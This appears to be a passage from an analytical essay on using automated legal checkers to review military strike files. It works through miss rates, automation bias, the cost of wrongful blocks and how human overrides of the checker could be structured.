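With these rates, adding the checker does more harm than good once the lawyer defers on more than about 44% of the files the checker passes. Deference to an advisory checker can rise past that level without anyone changing the software or the rules. Heller, who uses the evidence on automation to argue against human control, cites research showing that neither expertise nor warnings prevent people from trusting a machine too much, and that they trust it more as it becomes more reliable. One remedy is to make lawyers record their own view before they see the checker's verdict, but this takes longer, so a headquarters in a hurry presumably wouldn't do it.

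The arrangement in the last row lets through more unlawful strikes than either the lawyer or the checker alone. The checker passes 20% of unlawful strikes, and the lawyer, who can release flagged files, wrongly releases 10% of the other 80%. A force gets this result when it uses a checker to reduce the lawyers' reading. It can achieve the 2% figure only if a lawyer reads every file and cannot lift the checker's flag alone.

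Even so, letting the checker clear files could be an improvement in an overloaded headquarters. Ten lawyers with seven minutes for each of 1,000 files might miss 40% of the unlawful strikes, or 20 of 50. If the checker flags 40 unlawful strikes and 190 lawful ones, the lawyers have half an hour for each flagged file. If that brings them back to missing 10%, they miss 4 of the flagged strikes, which with the 10 the checker passed makes 14. A commander could reasonably prefer 14 to 20, although giving each lawyer fewer targets would be better than both. Lawyers should then also read a random sample of the passed files. If they read 77 of the 770, they would find about one of the ten unlawful strikes, enough over a few weeks to show that there is a problem.

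If a much better checker missed only 5%, a lawyer who always deferred to it would also miss 5%, half as many as a lawyer working alone. This is the strongest argument for replacement, and it may already hold for questions with settled answers. It can't extend to excessiveness, because nobody can calculate a miss rate without agreed answers.

Letting a checker clear attacks is easiest to defend where the question of excessive civilian harm rarely arises. Heller mentions missile defence and attacks on submarines at sea, where machines fight machines or few civilians are present. A lawyer would have little to add to a rule that cleared the interception of missiles over open water, but a rule that cleared strikes on warehouses in towns would omit nearly all the judgment a lawyer is there to provide.

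### The cost of wrongful blocks

Besides letting some unlawful strikes through, the checker in the example flags 190 lawful ones. At half an hour each, reviewing them takes 95 of the 120 hours that ten lawyers have in a day. Cutting the rate of false flags from 20% to 5% would save about 71 of those 95 hours, probably more than any other change to the checker.

If the blocks were final, 190 lawful attacks a day would not take place. No rule on attacks obliges a force to attack, but a wrongful block can still do harm. A rocket launcher that survives because of one may fire on a town an hour later. Troops denied an air strike may use artillery instead, which could kill more civilians. An enemy who worked out what triggers a block would park launchers beside it.

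People also start to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong, so lawyers who lift 19 flags out of 20 will lift the twentieth too quickly. As an example of such distrust, Heller cites the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with a Liberian tanker in 2017 after the captain had refused to trust a new navigation system that had proved glitchy.

Staff need a way to override a checker, and how hard that is should depend on the question. The basis for blocking a strike on a listed hospital is settled, so only a senior commander should be able to lift the block, after recording either that the list entry is wrong or what the enemy is doing there that ends the hospital's protection. A flag about expected deaths requires judgment, so a lawyer should be able to lift it with a written reason. The headquarters can then count how often staff lift each kind of flag. If they lift one kind nearly every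 time, either the rule is badly written or they have stopped reading the flags. A second lawyer should be able to tell which by reviewing twenty of those files.
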